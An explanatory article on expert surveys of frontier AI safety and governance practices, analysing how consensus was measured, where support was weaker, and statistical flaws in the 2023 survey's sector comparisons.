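# Expert surveys on frontier AI safety and governance practices: what experts agree on and how far the agreement can be trusted

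## How expert agreement is measured

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2023, several research groups have asked specialists which safety and governance practices these companies should follow, hoping to inform company policy, technical standards and law.

Experts almost all agree on some practices, but estimates of the danger from AI differ by orders of magnitude. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found that 98% of respondents backed each of five practices, including risk assessment before release and outside audits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%.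 Their own panel, using a looser definition of catastrophe, put the chance above 10% for most of the risks it rated. How far the agreement on practices can be trusted depends partly on how the researchers chose their experts and what they counted as agreement.

### The practices

Here, a practice is a policy, process or organisational structure meant to reduce risk. The statements in the 2023 survey were about "AGI labs", companies that say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues also included Microsoft and Meta because both did similar research, so the term covers much the same companies as "frontier developer".

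The pre-deployment risk assessment is the broadest of the recurring practices. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses what could go wrong, how it might happen and how serious the risk is. A dangerous capability evaluation is narrower, with testers checking whether the model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as manipulating people or helping someone build a weapon. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test the model for risky behaviours including persuasion and long-horizon planning. Such a test can show that a model is capable of something harmful, but the likelihood of harm also depends on who can use the model and which safeguards surround it. The evaluation is therefore best understood as one input to the risk assessment.

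Two practices bring in outsiders. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. The 2023 survey specifically covered external red teams. In a third-party model audit, a body independent of the developer examines the model's safety. An audit is more formal because the auditor has to reach a judgement about the model, while a red team may only list the failures it found. Schuett and colleagues asked separately about third-party governance audits, which examine how the company makes decisions.

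Other practices apply largely after release. Safety restrictions limit who can use a model, how they can use it and whether the model can access the internet. Incident reporting means telling public authorities and other developers about accidents and near misses, for instance through a shared database. Security measures protect the model and the company's systems against theft and sabotage. They range from complying with general information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, to requiring at least two people to make any critical decision, to building defences that can keep out a nation state.

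### Samples and scales

Researchers who survey AI safety experts rely on a purposive sample, meaning that they choose respondents for their expertise. They can't draw people at random, as an ordinary opinion poll does, because nobody has a complete list of AI safety experts. Random sampling lets a statistician calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. Schuett and colleagues first picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and then added some experts from outside those organisations. They used publications and job roles as signs of expertise.

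The sampling frame is the list of people the researchers invite, and the response rate is the share of them who answer. In the 2023 survey, 51 of 92 invited experts responded, a rate of 55.4%. A high rate gives some assurance that the answers reflect the views of the people on the list, but not the views of specialists the researchers never thought to invite. Some studies lack a complete frame. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so they could calculate a response rate (20%) only for the 826 people they had invited from their own database or on another participant's recommendation.

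Most of the surveys present a statement and ask respondents how much they agree with it on a five-point scale, known as a Likert scale. Schuett and colleagues scored the answers as strongly disagree (−2), somewhat disagree (−1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). The agreement rate is the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree, and the mean agreement (M) is the average score.

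The agreement rate and the mean can give different impressions of the same answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey could answer "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues left those answers out of the mean but kept them in the percentages. If 15 of 20 people strongly agree with a practice and five answer "I don't know", the agreement rate is 75% but the mean is 2, the highest possible. The mean can also hide disagreement. It is 1 if all 20 people somewhat agree, and also if 15 strongly agree and five strongly disagree.

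Some methodologists object to any use of the mean because agreement scales are ordinal. The answers have an order, but the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" may not be as large as the step from "somewhat" to "strongly agree". *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a narrative review, therefore advises against defining consensus by the mean. Researchers usually use the median instead, which is the middle answer once all the answers are in order. They often pair it with a simple measure of dispersion, the interquartile range, which is the distance spanned by the middle half of the answers.

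The choice between mean and median may matter less in practice than the objection suggests. *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023) ranked the items in two medical expert surveys by mean, by median and by the number of participants who scored an item above a fixed level. The rankings correlated at above 0.9 in every comparison and matched best for the top items.

### The Delphi method

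A single questionnaire records what experts think before they have heard one another's reasons. The Delphi method adds an exchange of those reasons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts, including those of how technology would affect warfare. Since the 1980s, it has been used most in medicine.

*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the Delphi procedure. Researchers pick a panel by hand and send it a questionnaire. Panellists answer anonymously and explain their answers. The researchers compile the results and show each panellist how their answers compare with everyone else's, and the panellist can then confirm or revise them. The cycle repeats until the answers stop changing, the panel reaches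 consensus or a set number of rounds has been completed. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds they showed their experts histograms of the ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments.

Anonymity is meant to keep senior or forceful people from dominating, but it does not remove the pull of the majority, since the feedback shows each panellist where the majority stands. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when the feedback showed agreement above 75% than when it showed less. The review also raises the possibility that some experts go along with the majority just to end the process. Experts may therefore converge between rounds because the arguments persuaded them, or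 only because they saw what the majority thought. Their written reasons can help to distinguish the two, if researchers analyse them properly, but 62% of the 287 health studies in the review did not report how the open-ended answers were analysed.

Researchers use a Policy Delphi to find where experts disagree and what assumptions lie behind each position, often with a deliberately mixed panel. Its designers intended it for policy questions that lack a single correct answer, where a forced consensus would hide the most useful information. Low agreement, a disappointing result in a consensus Delphi, may therefore be the main finding. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used the method to study European AI regulation. They asked experts to rate separately how probable and how desirable a development was. They also let new people join in the second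 round, which a conventional Delphi would not normally allow, because they valued a wider range of views above a settled group position.

### What counts as consensus

Consensus has no standard definition. Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of the studies they reviewed used some form of percentage agreement, but researchers choose the threshold themselves. Niederberger and Spranger's earlier overview of 12 reviews, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020), includes one review in which thresholds ranged from 20% to 100% and another that found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus. Thresholds of 70% to 80% are common. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* suggests 90% or more for questions that demand great precision, such as guidelines on end-of-life care.

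Suppose 20 experts rate a practice, and 11 strongly agree, 7 somewhat agree and 2 somewhat disagree. Eighteen of the 20 agree, so the agreement rate is 90%. The mean is (11 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 2 × −1) ÷ 20 = 1.35. The median is 2, because the tenth and eleventh ratings, in order of size, are both "strongly agree".

The 20 invented ratings easily meet a simple majority rule for consensus. Saeri and colleagues set a stricter rule for their panel's ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. At least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to fall exactly on it. Eighteen of the 20 invented ratings are within one point of the median, which just meets the 90% requirement, but only 11 (55%) are exactly on it, so the practice fails. Two of the seven ratings one point below the median would have to move up to "strongly agree"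 for it to pass.

Rules from other Delphi studies also give conflicting results when applied to these 20 ratings. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, the protocol for a panel on nursing work in Norway, combines a percentage with a minimum median. *Important Health Care Components to Promote Sexual and Reproductive Health* adds a requirement that at least half the panel give the same rating, to guard against scattered answers. *Q sample construction*, a study of opinions about codeine dependence, uses only the interquartile range. *Updating international consensus on best practice in care of the dying* uses all three kinds of measure. The table shows each rule converted to the scale from −2 to 2.

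| Rule for consensus | What the 20 ratings give | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% agree | 90% agree | Yes |
| At least 80% agree; median of 1 or higher | 90% agree; median 2 | Yes |
| At least 80% agree; at least 50% give the same rating | 90% agree; 55% give the same rating | Yes |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | Interquartile range 1 | Yes |
| At least 80% agree; median 2; interquartile range 0 | 90% agree; median 2; interquartile range 1 | No |
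| At least 90% within one point of the median; more than 60% on it | 90% within one point; 55% on it | No |

The requirement of a zero interquartile range comes from the study on care of the dying. The researchers set such a strict threshold for the first round because they expected "acceptability bias", a readiness among participants to approve whatever the questionnaire proposed. They would have classed the 20 ratings as "high agreement", one step below the required "very high agreement", and considered revising the item for another round.

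The rules also measure different things. The percentage of people who agree measures support, while an interquartile range, or the share of ratings close to the median, measures how tightly the answers cluster, whatever those answers are. Twenty experts who all "somewhat agree" would satisfy the rule of Saeri and colleagues with a mean of only 1.0, although they are less enthusiastic than the 20 in the example. Twenty who all "strongly disagree" would also satisfy it. Readers therefore need to know the direction and strength of the answers to interpret a report of consensus.

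Webbe and colleagues tested how much the choice of consensus rule matters by applying nine published rules to the final-round ratings from their two medical surveys, in which participants had scored possible outcomes for clinical trials by importance. Of the 114 outcomes in the survey on newborn care, 5 met the strictest rule for consensus and 44 met the most lenient. In the other survey, on a birth defect of the abdominal wall, the range was 7 to 39 out of 87. They also compared each set with the outcomes chosen at a later face-to-face meeting, using an index on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The rule that matched best for newborn care scored 0.92 there but only 0.34 for the birth defect. Neither survey concerned AI, but the choice of rule can matter in the same way wherever researchers turn a spread of ratings into a yes or no.

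The length of the scale can also affect the result. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off, in which the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. This was partly because the researchers counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale.

A researcher who has already seen the ratings can pick the consensus rule that gives the more attractive result. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, called for Delphi researchers to register their analysis plans beforehand. In the reviews that Niederberger and Spranger compared, the share of studies that had defined consensus in advance ranged from 43% to 89%. Conventional rules can also be poorly supported. According to *Q sample construction*, several authors justify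 the interquartile range rule by citing two older studies, but those studies used half the interquartile range and did not report using a five-point scale.

The surveys on AI also differ in how they define consensus. Schuett and colleagues registered their analysis plan before the survey and based their claim of "broad consensus" on agreement rates and majorities. Ojanen and colleagues graded consensus as high above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. Saeri and colleagues applied their strict rule only to vulnerability and responsibility. For the severity of each risk, they asked every expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They set no consensus criterion for severity because they judged that the usual thresholds do not suit probability distributions.

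## The 2023 survey of 50 practices

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In their view, frontier developers had taken some measures to reduce the risks of their models, but best practices had not yet emerged. They wanted to find out which practices already had broad support among specialists and which needed more work.

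### How the survey worked

Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. About half of them came from frontier developers, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Respondents read short definitions of "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices", then rated statements about what AGI labs should do.

The team drew the 50 statements from what individual companies were already doing, such as pre-deployment risk assessment, and from plans, such as OpenAI's announcement that it would commission third-party model audits. It also used proposals in the research literature, including incident reporting and third-party governance audits, and conversations with experts and colleagues. The list therefore leans towards measures that developers had already accepted in principle, as a reviewer for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research,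 also pointed out.

Thirty of the statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Between 36 and 39 people answered each optional statement, which brought the total to 2,285 answers, or about 45 per person. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. That is less than 15 seconds per statement, including time for the definitions and the questions about gender and workplace. Respondents could react to a general principle in that time, but could hardly work out what following it would cost a company.

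Three days before the survey closed, the seven authors held a one-hour online workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. The attendees discussed how to create and implement safety practices, and the authors reminded them to fill in the questionnaire. Some respondents may therefore have answered after hearing the views of the authors and other experts. Schuett and colleagues do not compare answers given before and after the workshop.

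### What the respondents agreed on

Of the 2,285 answers, 1,284 (56%) were "strongly agree" and 677 (30%) were "somewhat agree". Only 103 (4.5%) expressed any disagreement, while 123 were neutral and 98 were "I don't know". The agreement rate averaged 85.2% across the 50 practices, and the mean agreement was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

Schuett and colleagues call this a broad consensus because a majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. A majority strongly agreed with 28. Some Delphi researchers use stricter rules. If at least 80% of respondents must agree, 38 practices qualify. For parts of their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues required answers to cluster tightly around the median. Under that rule, 17 practices qualify (19 if "I don't know" answers are excluded). Those 17 also have the highest means, so the choice of rule affects how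 many practices qualify more than which ones are at the top.

Seven practices had an agreement rate of 98%:

- pre-deployment risk assessment
- dangerous capability evaluations
- third-party model audits
- safety restrictions on the use of a model
- red teaming by outsiders
- monitoring of deployed systems and their uses
- internal review of research for potential harms before publication

In this sample, 98% means 50 of 51 people. The remaining response was neutral for risk assessment and for safety restrictions, and "I don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations. One person somewhat disagreed with audits and one with monitoring. Red teaming and internal review each received one "strongly disagree".

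Seven practices drew no disagreement. Three of them are also on the 98% list: pre-deployment risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations and safety restrictions. The other four were sharing information about security threats within the industry, screening customers before giving them access to powerful models, publishing a strategy for keeping systems safe and aligned, and having a significant fraction of staff work on safety rather than capabilities. Although no one disagreed with customer screening, fewer than half of those who answered the question strongly agreed with it, and its mean score was 1.35.

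The table shows 16 of the 50 practices, with figures from *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023). Only the percentages include the "I don't know" answers.

| Practice | M | Agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 98% | 92% | 0% | 51 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 98% | 86% | 2% | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98% | 84% | 0% | 51 |
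| Red teaming | 1.76 | 98% | 82% | 0% | 51 |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | 96% | 76% | 2% | 51 |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.61 | 92% | 75% | 0% | 51 |
| Military-grade information security | 1.40 | 88% | 59% | 2% | 51 |
| Staged deployment | 1.33 | 92% | 49% | 0% | 51 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1.25 | 84% | 57% | 0% | 51 |
| Registering large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | 78% | 37% | 4% | 51 |
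| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 57% | 27% | 25% | 51 |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 78% | 28% | 3% | 36 |
| Notifying a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 25% | 6% | 51 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 0.72 | 59% | 18% | 18% | 39 |
| Avoiding jumps in capabilities | 0.64 | 57% | 22% | 11% | 37 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42% | 11% | 16% | 38 |

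### Where support was weaker

Respondents agreed more strongly that models need safety restrictions than that labs should release them in particular ways. "Appropriate safety restrictions" had a mean score of 1.80. Staged deployment, in which a company starts with few users and applications and expands as its confidence grows, had a mean of 1.33. Providing models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model without receiving a copy of it, had a mean of 1.19. The API score might have been lower if the item had been worded like the others, as something labs should do rather than something they should "strongly consider".

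The statement on open-sourcing was that AGI labs should not release powerful models openly unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. It divided respondents more than its mean of 1.25 suggests. Of the 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed, seven disagreed, one was neutral, and nobody answered "I don't know". Seven respondents disagreed, though none strongly, that developers should treat a significant update much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment.

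Four of the five practices with the lowest mean scores involve telling outsiders about a model, or showing it to them, before its release. The outsiders are another lab in two cases, a state body in one, and the people the model will harm in another. The fifth practice is to avoid deploying models that are much more capable than any existing ones. Audits and external red teams also bring in outsiders before release and were among the most popular practices, so respondents were not hostile to outsiders in general. The difference may be that a company commissions its own auditors and red teams, whereas a notification gives information to a competitor or a government.

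The questionnaire did not ask for reasons, so Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether respondents thought notifying other labs was undesirable or merely impractical. They suggest it may be more practical than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day Anthropic released Claude. They see this as a possible sign that labs already notify one another, but acknowledge it may have been a coincidence.

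Support was also more moderate for the management structures that large companies in other industries use to control risk. A board risk committee had a mean of 1.39, a chief risk officer 1.38 and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board 1.29. Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence in 2023 that any of the labs had these structures, and called this a noticeable gap. Red teaming, which scored 1.76, was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But support was not limited to what the companies already did. Risk assessment before training and emergency response plans both had a mean of 1.65, although Schuett and colleagues found no public information that the labs had either.

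### The "I don't know" answers

Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, from 13 of the 51 respondents (25.5%). It means managing all of an organisation's risks within a single framework. The statement named two such frameworks as examples, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO 31000. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents knew neither the concept nor the examples, and write that their description should have been more accessible.

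The next highest shares were for notifying affected parties (22.2%), scrutiny by other labs (17.9%), notifying other labs (15.8%) and complying with information security standards (13.7%). Agreement rates depend heavily on whether these answers are counted. Excluding them raises agreement on enterprise risk management from 57% of all respondents to 76% of the 38 who expressed a view, and agreement on security standards from 78% to 91%.

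Agreement with notifying other labs, the one practice without a majority, rises less when the "I don't know" answers are left out, from 42% to exactly half. This practice also had the largest share of neutral answers, at 28.9%. Of the 38 people who answered, 17 were neutral or didn't know and only five disagreed, so the lack of a majority reflects uncertainty more than opposition.

### Differences between sectors

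Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AGI labs agreed more on average (M = 1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). They describe both differences from the labs as statistically significant (p < 0.001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. In *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that the experts closest to the technology seemed to agree most. The evidence for this is weak, but the result would be striking if it held, since these experts' employers would have to follow the practices.

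#### The pooled ratings

Schuett and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every value from one group with every value from the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, with ties counting as half, so it cannot exceed the total number of pairs. If each person had contributed a single average score, the 25 lab respondents and 13 academics would have formed 25 × 13 = 325 pairs. Schuett and colleagues report a U of 325,295, so they must have entered each rating separately, as if the labs' more than 1,100 ratings had each come from a different person.

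The test assumes that the values are independent, but one person's ratings are not. Someone who favours regulation, or who tends to tick "strongly agree", will give many items high ratings. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of researchers who test ten rats on three consecutive days. If they treat the 30 measurements as independent, the difference between treated and untreated rats has a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If they count ten rats instead, the same test statistic gives a p-value of 0.069. In another of Lazic's examples, a modest correlation of 0.30 within two groups of ten raises the rate of false positives from the intended 5% to 37%. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, write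 that the error affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

The survey has many more values per person than the rat experiment. If each person gives m ratings and the average correlation between them is ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of a group's mean as approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent ratings. With 45 ratings per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1 + 44 × 0.1 = 5.4. A result with an apparent p-value of 0.001 would then have a corrected p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant.

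The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because Schuett and colleagues do not report the true figure. They also do not say how far below 0.001 their p-values are. The reported values are almost certainly too small, but outsiders cannot work out by how much, because the team withheld the demographic data to protect respondents' anonymity. The team could settle this by averaging each person's answers and comparing the averages.

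#### Figures that do not match

The published numbers also conflict with one another. Schuett and colleagues report a U of 1,106,715 for the comparison between labs and civil society. Even if all 25 lab respondents and all 13 civil society respondents had answered all 50 items, their ratings would form only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, and U cannot exceed the number of pairs. The reported value therefore cannot have come from the groups described in the paper.

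The item-by-item results in the appendix of *Towards best practices in AGI safety* do not reproduce the gap between the sectors either. The averages over the 50 practices are about 1.42 for the labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. Academics had the higher mean on 28 practices and lab respondents on 20, with two ties. Averaging over items instead of individual ratings does not explain the mismatch, because weighting the labs' means by the number of people who answered each item gives 1.44, well short of 1.54.

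Unless these figures can be reconciled, the survey gives no good reason to think that lab staff agreed with the practices more than other respondents did. It also gives no sign that they agreed much less. This second point matters more for how most readers use the survey, because a consensus that excluded the labs would be less useful to anyone hoping they will act voluntarily.

#### Individual practices

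Schuett and colleagues used chi-squared tests for single practices, comparing how often each group gave each answer. Pseudoreplication does not arise here because each person gave only one answer per practice. No practice showed a significant difference between sectors, though some of the gaps were wide.

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
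| Registering large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notifying a state body before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Access to deployed models for independent researchers | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab respondents were less supportive than others of pausing their own work and involving the state, and more supportive of scrutiny by other labs. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. When all respondents outside the labs are combined, the gap between them and lab respondents is more than twice its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample) on only three practices: pausing, notifying a state body and scrutiny by other labs. With 50 comparisons, we would expect two or three gaps of that size by chance alone.

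The lack of significant differences between groups is only weak evidence that they agree. The groups were small, and the correction for the number of tests, though appropriate, made it harder for any single gap to count as significant. The paper warns that tests on so few people "may lack sensitivity". It also reports no significant differences between the 32 men and 14 women who gave their gender.

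#### The search for camps

To look for divisions among respondents other than by sector, Schuett and colleagues ran a preregistered cluster analysis. They used k-means, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to the average of their own group. Two standard checks on solutions with two to ten groups suggested using four. But when they condensed the data to two dimensions and plotted them, the four groups were poorly separated.

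This result is consistent with general agreement, in which respondents differ in degree and do not fall into rival schools, but does not establish it. The analysis excluded respondents who had not given their gender or sector, which left at most 46 people, a small sample for analyzing answers to 50 questions. It also included gender and sector as variables alongside the answers, so some of the grouping could reflect those characteristics instead of respondents' opinions. The paper lists the small sample, the scaling of the variables and the possible shape of the clusters as reasons why the method might have missed real groups.

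### The defence of abstract statements

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement, and expect respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. They nevertheless call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argue that somebody must establish which general ideas have support before others work out the details and turn them into standards and regulations. One survey could not do both, and longer, more specific statements would have left room for fewer practices.

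The wording of the statements left a great deal open. They called for "appropriate" restrictions, "adequate" measures against espionage, and a pause if developers detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. It would be hard to oppose any of these without seeming to favour inadequate security or recklessness. The statements also gave no dates, as the paper points out, so one respondent may have agreed that labs should adopt a practice now, and another that they should do so as they approach AGI.

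Support can fall as a statement becomes more demanding, as the security items suggest. Having a plan for responding to security incidents had a mean of 1.74, taking adequate measures against espionage had 1.63, and eventually matching or exceeding the security of intelligence agencies had 1.40. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different practices, but it agrees with the authors' expectation.

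They suspect that respondents hesitated over staged deployment, API access and open-sourcing because those statements were too general, when the right strategy depends on the circumstances. This explanation for the lower scores is compatible with the earlier one, though the two seem at first to conflict. Readers can easily accept a vague goal because each can fill in a sensible version of it, but when a specific method is recommended for all cases, they are likely to think of exceptions.

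Whether the defence succeeds depends on how people use the results. The survey is a good guide to which practices deserve further work. Both reviewers for The Unjournal rated it highly, although one objected that agreement in principle leaves out the trade-offs of real governance. Schuett and colleagues recommend some uses for which agreement in principle is enough, such as a "gap analysis" in which a company checks which practices it lacks. They also suggest that regulators could use the findings to decide which specific provisions to include in law, such as a requirement to audit powerful systems before deployment. To write that requirement, a regulator would need to know who may act as auditor, what the auditor must see and what happens if the model fails. The 50 respondents who endorsed audits did not specify these details and may well disagree about them.

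Workshop participants named the lack of suitable evaluation criteria as an obstacle, for example in audits and dangerous capability evaluations, although these were two of the three most strongly supported practices. They also asked how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information, and how to test in a falsifiable way whether a system is aligned.

Other obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed on the details. A company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same, or might keep racing for fear that a less responsible developer would build advanced AI first. Practices that require labs to cooperate could conflict with antitrust law. If a company disclosed a risk, its report could be used as evidence against it in court. The questionnaire did not ask respondents to weigh the practices against any of these obstacles.

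### The practices missing from the list

At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could name practices that it had left out. They suggested 50 more by the authors' count, including a few near-duplicates, such as two proposals for realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Two respondents suggested an internal review board, and two suggested a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with another developer and help it if it comes close to building AGI first. No other suggestion came from more than one person. Several respondents also raised the need to balance profit against benefit to society, for instance through a governance structure that allows a company to give up profit.

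Some respondents suggested extending practices already on the list, such as by testing models for danger during training instead of only before release, protecting whistleblowers, and tracking how far models can automate AI research. Other suggestions went considerably further. One was to cap the size of models, and another was for developers to replace a single ever-larger model with a group of smaller ones that communicate in English, so that investigators could read the logs after an incident.

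A third set of suggestions concerned people and interests that the original statements hardly mentioned. Respondents wanted citizens' assemblies to help decide how much risk is acceptable, disclosure of the labour behind training data and of the environmental cost of powerful systems, and precautions in case AI systems turn out to be sentient. Nobody rated these suggestions, so there is no way to know whether they would have had as much support as the original 50. But there were enough of them to suggest that agreement was high partly because of which practices were on the list. The survey listed practices that were already in use, planned or under discussion, and respondents with other priorities could record them only in a text box at the end.

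## The 2024 survey on which measures would work

Schuett and colleagues asked only what developers should do, and an expert can think developers should adopt a practice without expecting it to reduce risk very much. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts which measures would work. They hoped to inform the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and the code of practice, due by May 2025, that would explain how to comply. The two surveys are not fully independent, because Noemi Dreksler worked on both.

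### How the survey worked

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 experts in August 2024, and 76 (25%) completed the questionnaire. The team excluded answers from another 29 who started but did not finish. Twenty-nine of the 76 were experts in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure. Only six worked in industry.

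The team drew its candidate measures from academic papers, company reports and policy documents. It looked for measures that had a plausible link to lower risk, that experts had recommended for similar risks, or that some companies had adopted and others had not. This produced 37 candidates, which the team cut to 27 after a preliminary survey. Because the team had already screened the measures for promise, some agreement that they would work is unsurprising.

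The questionnaire differed from the 2023 one in three ways:

- Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination.
- They could mark a measure "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature for anyone to implement it robustly.
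- They had to choose the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce systemic risk most.

Everyone rated the measures for all four risks, whatever their own field, so specialists in discrimination also judged how to prevent attacks with biological weapons. Each person gave 108 ratings.

### Effectiveness by risk

On average, 61% of respondents agreed that a given measure would reduce a given risk, compared with an average agreement rate of 85% in 2023. The lists and the respondents also differed, so the change of question may not explain the whole gap, but agreement was lower on similar items too. In 2023, 78% wanted developers to register large training runs with a state body, while in 2024 only 32% to 46%, depending on the risk, thought that registering such runs in advance would be effective. The two results are compatible, since registration keeps a government informed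 but does not itself make a model safer.

The table shows 16 of the 27 measures, with figures worked out from Uuk and colleagues' charts. The first four columns give the agreement rate for each risk among all 76 respondents. The last gives the percentage who put the measure in their top ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
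| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 53 |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 49 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 45 |
| External assessment of testing procedures | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 45 |
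| Input and output filtering | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 42 |
| Advanced information security | 63 | 49 | 66 | 36 | 41 |
| Staged deployment | 59 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 41 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Risk assessment before development | 61 | 55 | 66 | 53 | 34 |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42 | 32 | 46 | 34 | 18 |
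| Unlearning techniques | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

Intolerable-risk thresholds are limits on risk or capability, set by a third party, that require a company to stop development or deployment immediately if its model crosses them. Unlearning techniques are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

Respondents expected the measures to work best against CBRN risks, where agreement averaged 70%, and worst against harm to democratic processes, where it averaged 52%. This is probably because many of the measures work by finding a dangerous capability in a model before its release. Testers can check whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but harm to democracy may build up slowly through ordinary use. Some respondents similarly warned in their comments that audits could miss slowly evolving risks and that safety drills suit sudden emergencies better than gradual change.

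Some low figures partly reflect unfamiliarity. For advanced information security, between 21% and 25% of respondents answered "I don't know", depending on the risk. Excluding those answers, agreement that it would protect critical sectors rises from 63% to 80%. For bias, agreement rises only from 36% to 47%, which makes sense because securing a model doesn't make it less biased.

### Feasibility

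Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered every measure technically feasible. They calculated this by subtracting the percentage who chose "not feasible" from 100%, so it includes anyone who answered "I don't know". For unlearning, 8% chose "not feasible", but a further 25% to 30% did not know whether it would be effective. A safer conclusion is that few experts were confident that any of the measures was impossible.

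More people marked customer screening as infeasible (9%) than any other measure, although nobody had opposed it in 2023. Unlearning came next, followed at 7% by safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The question covered only scientific and technical maturity, so a measure could count as feasible even if it was very expensive or no company would accept it.

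### What the top-ten lists add

A respondent who rates measures one at a time can approve of all of them, but one who must choose ten out of 27 has to leave out 17, including some they think would work. If respondents had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared in 37% of the lists. Thirteen of the 27 appeared in fewer.

For critical sectors, nine measures had agreement rates between 71% and 79%, too close to rank with 76 respondents. The share of respondents who put each of these nine in their top ten varied more, from 36% for giving vetted researchers access to models to 64% for third-party audits.

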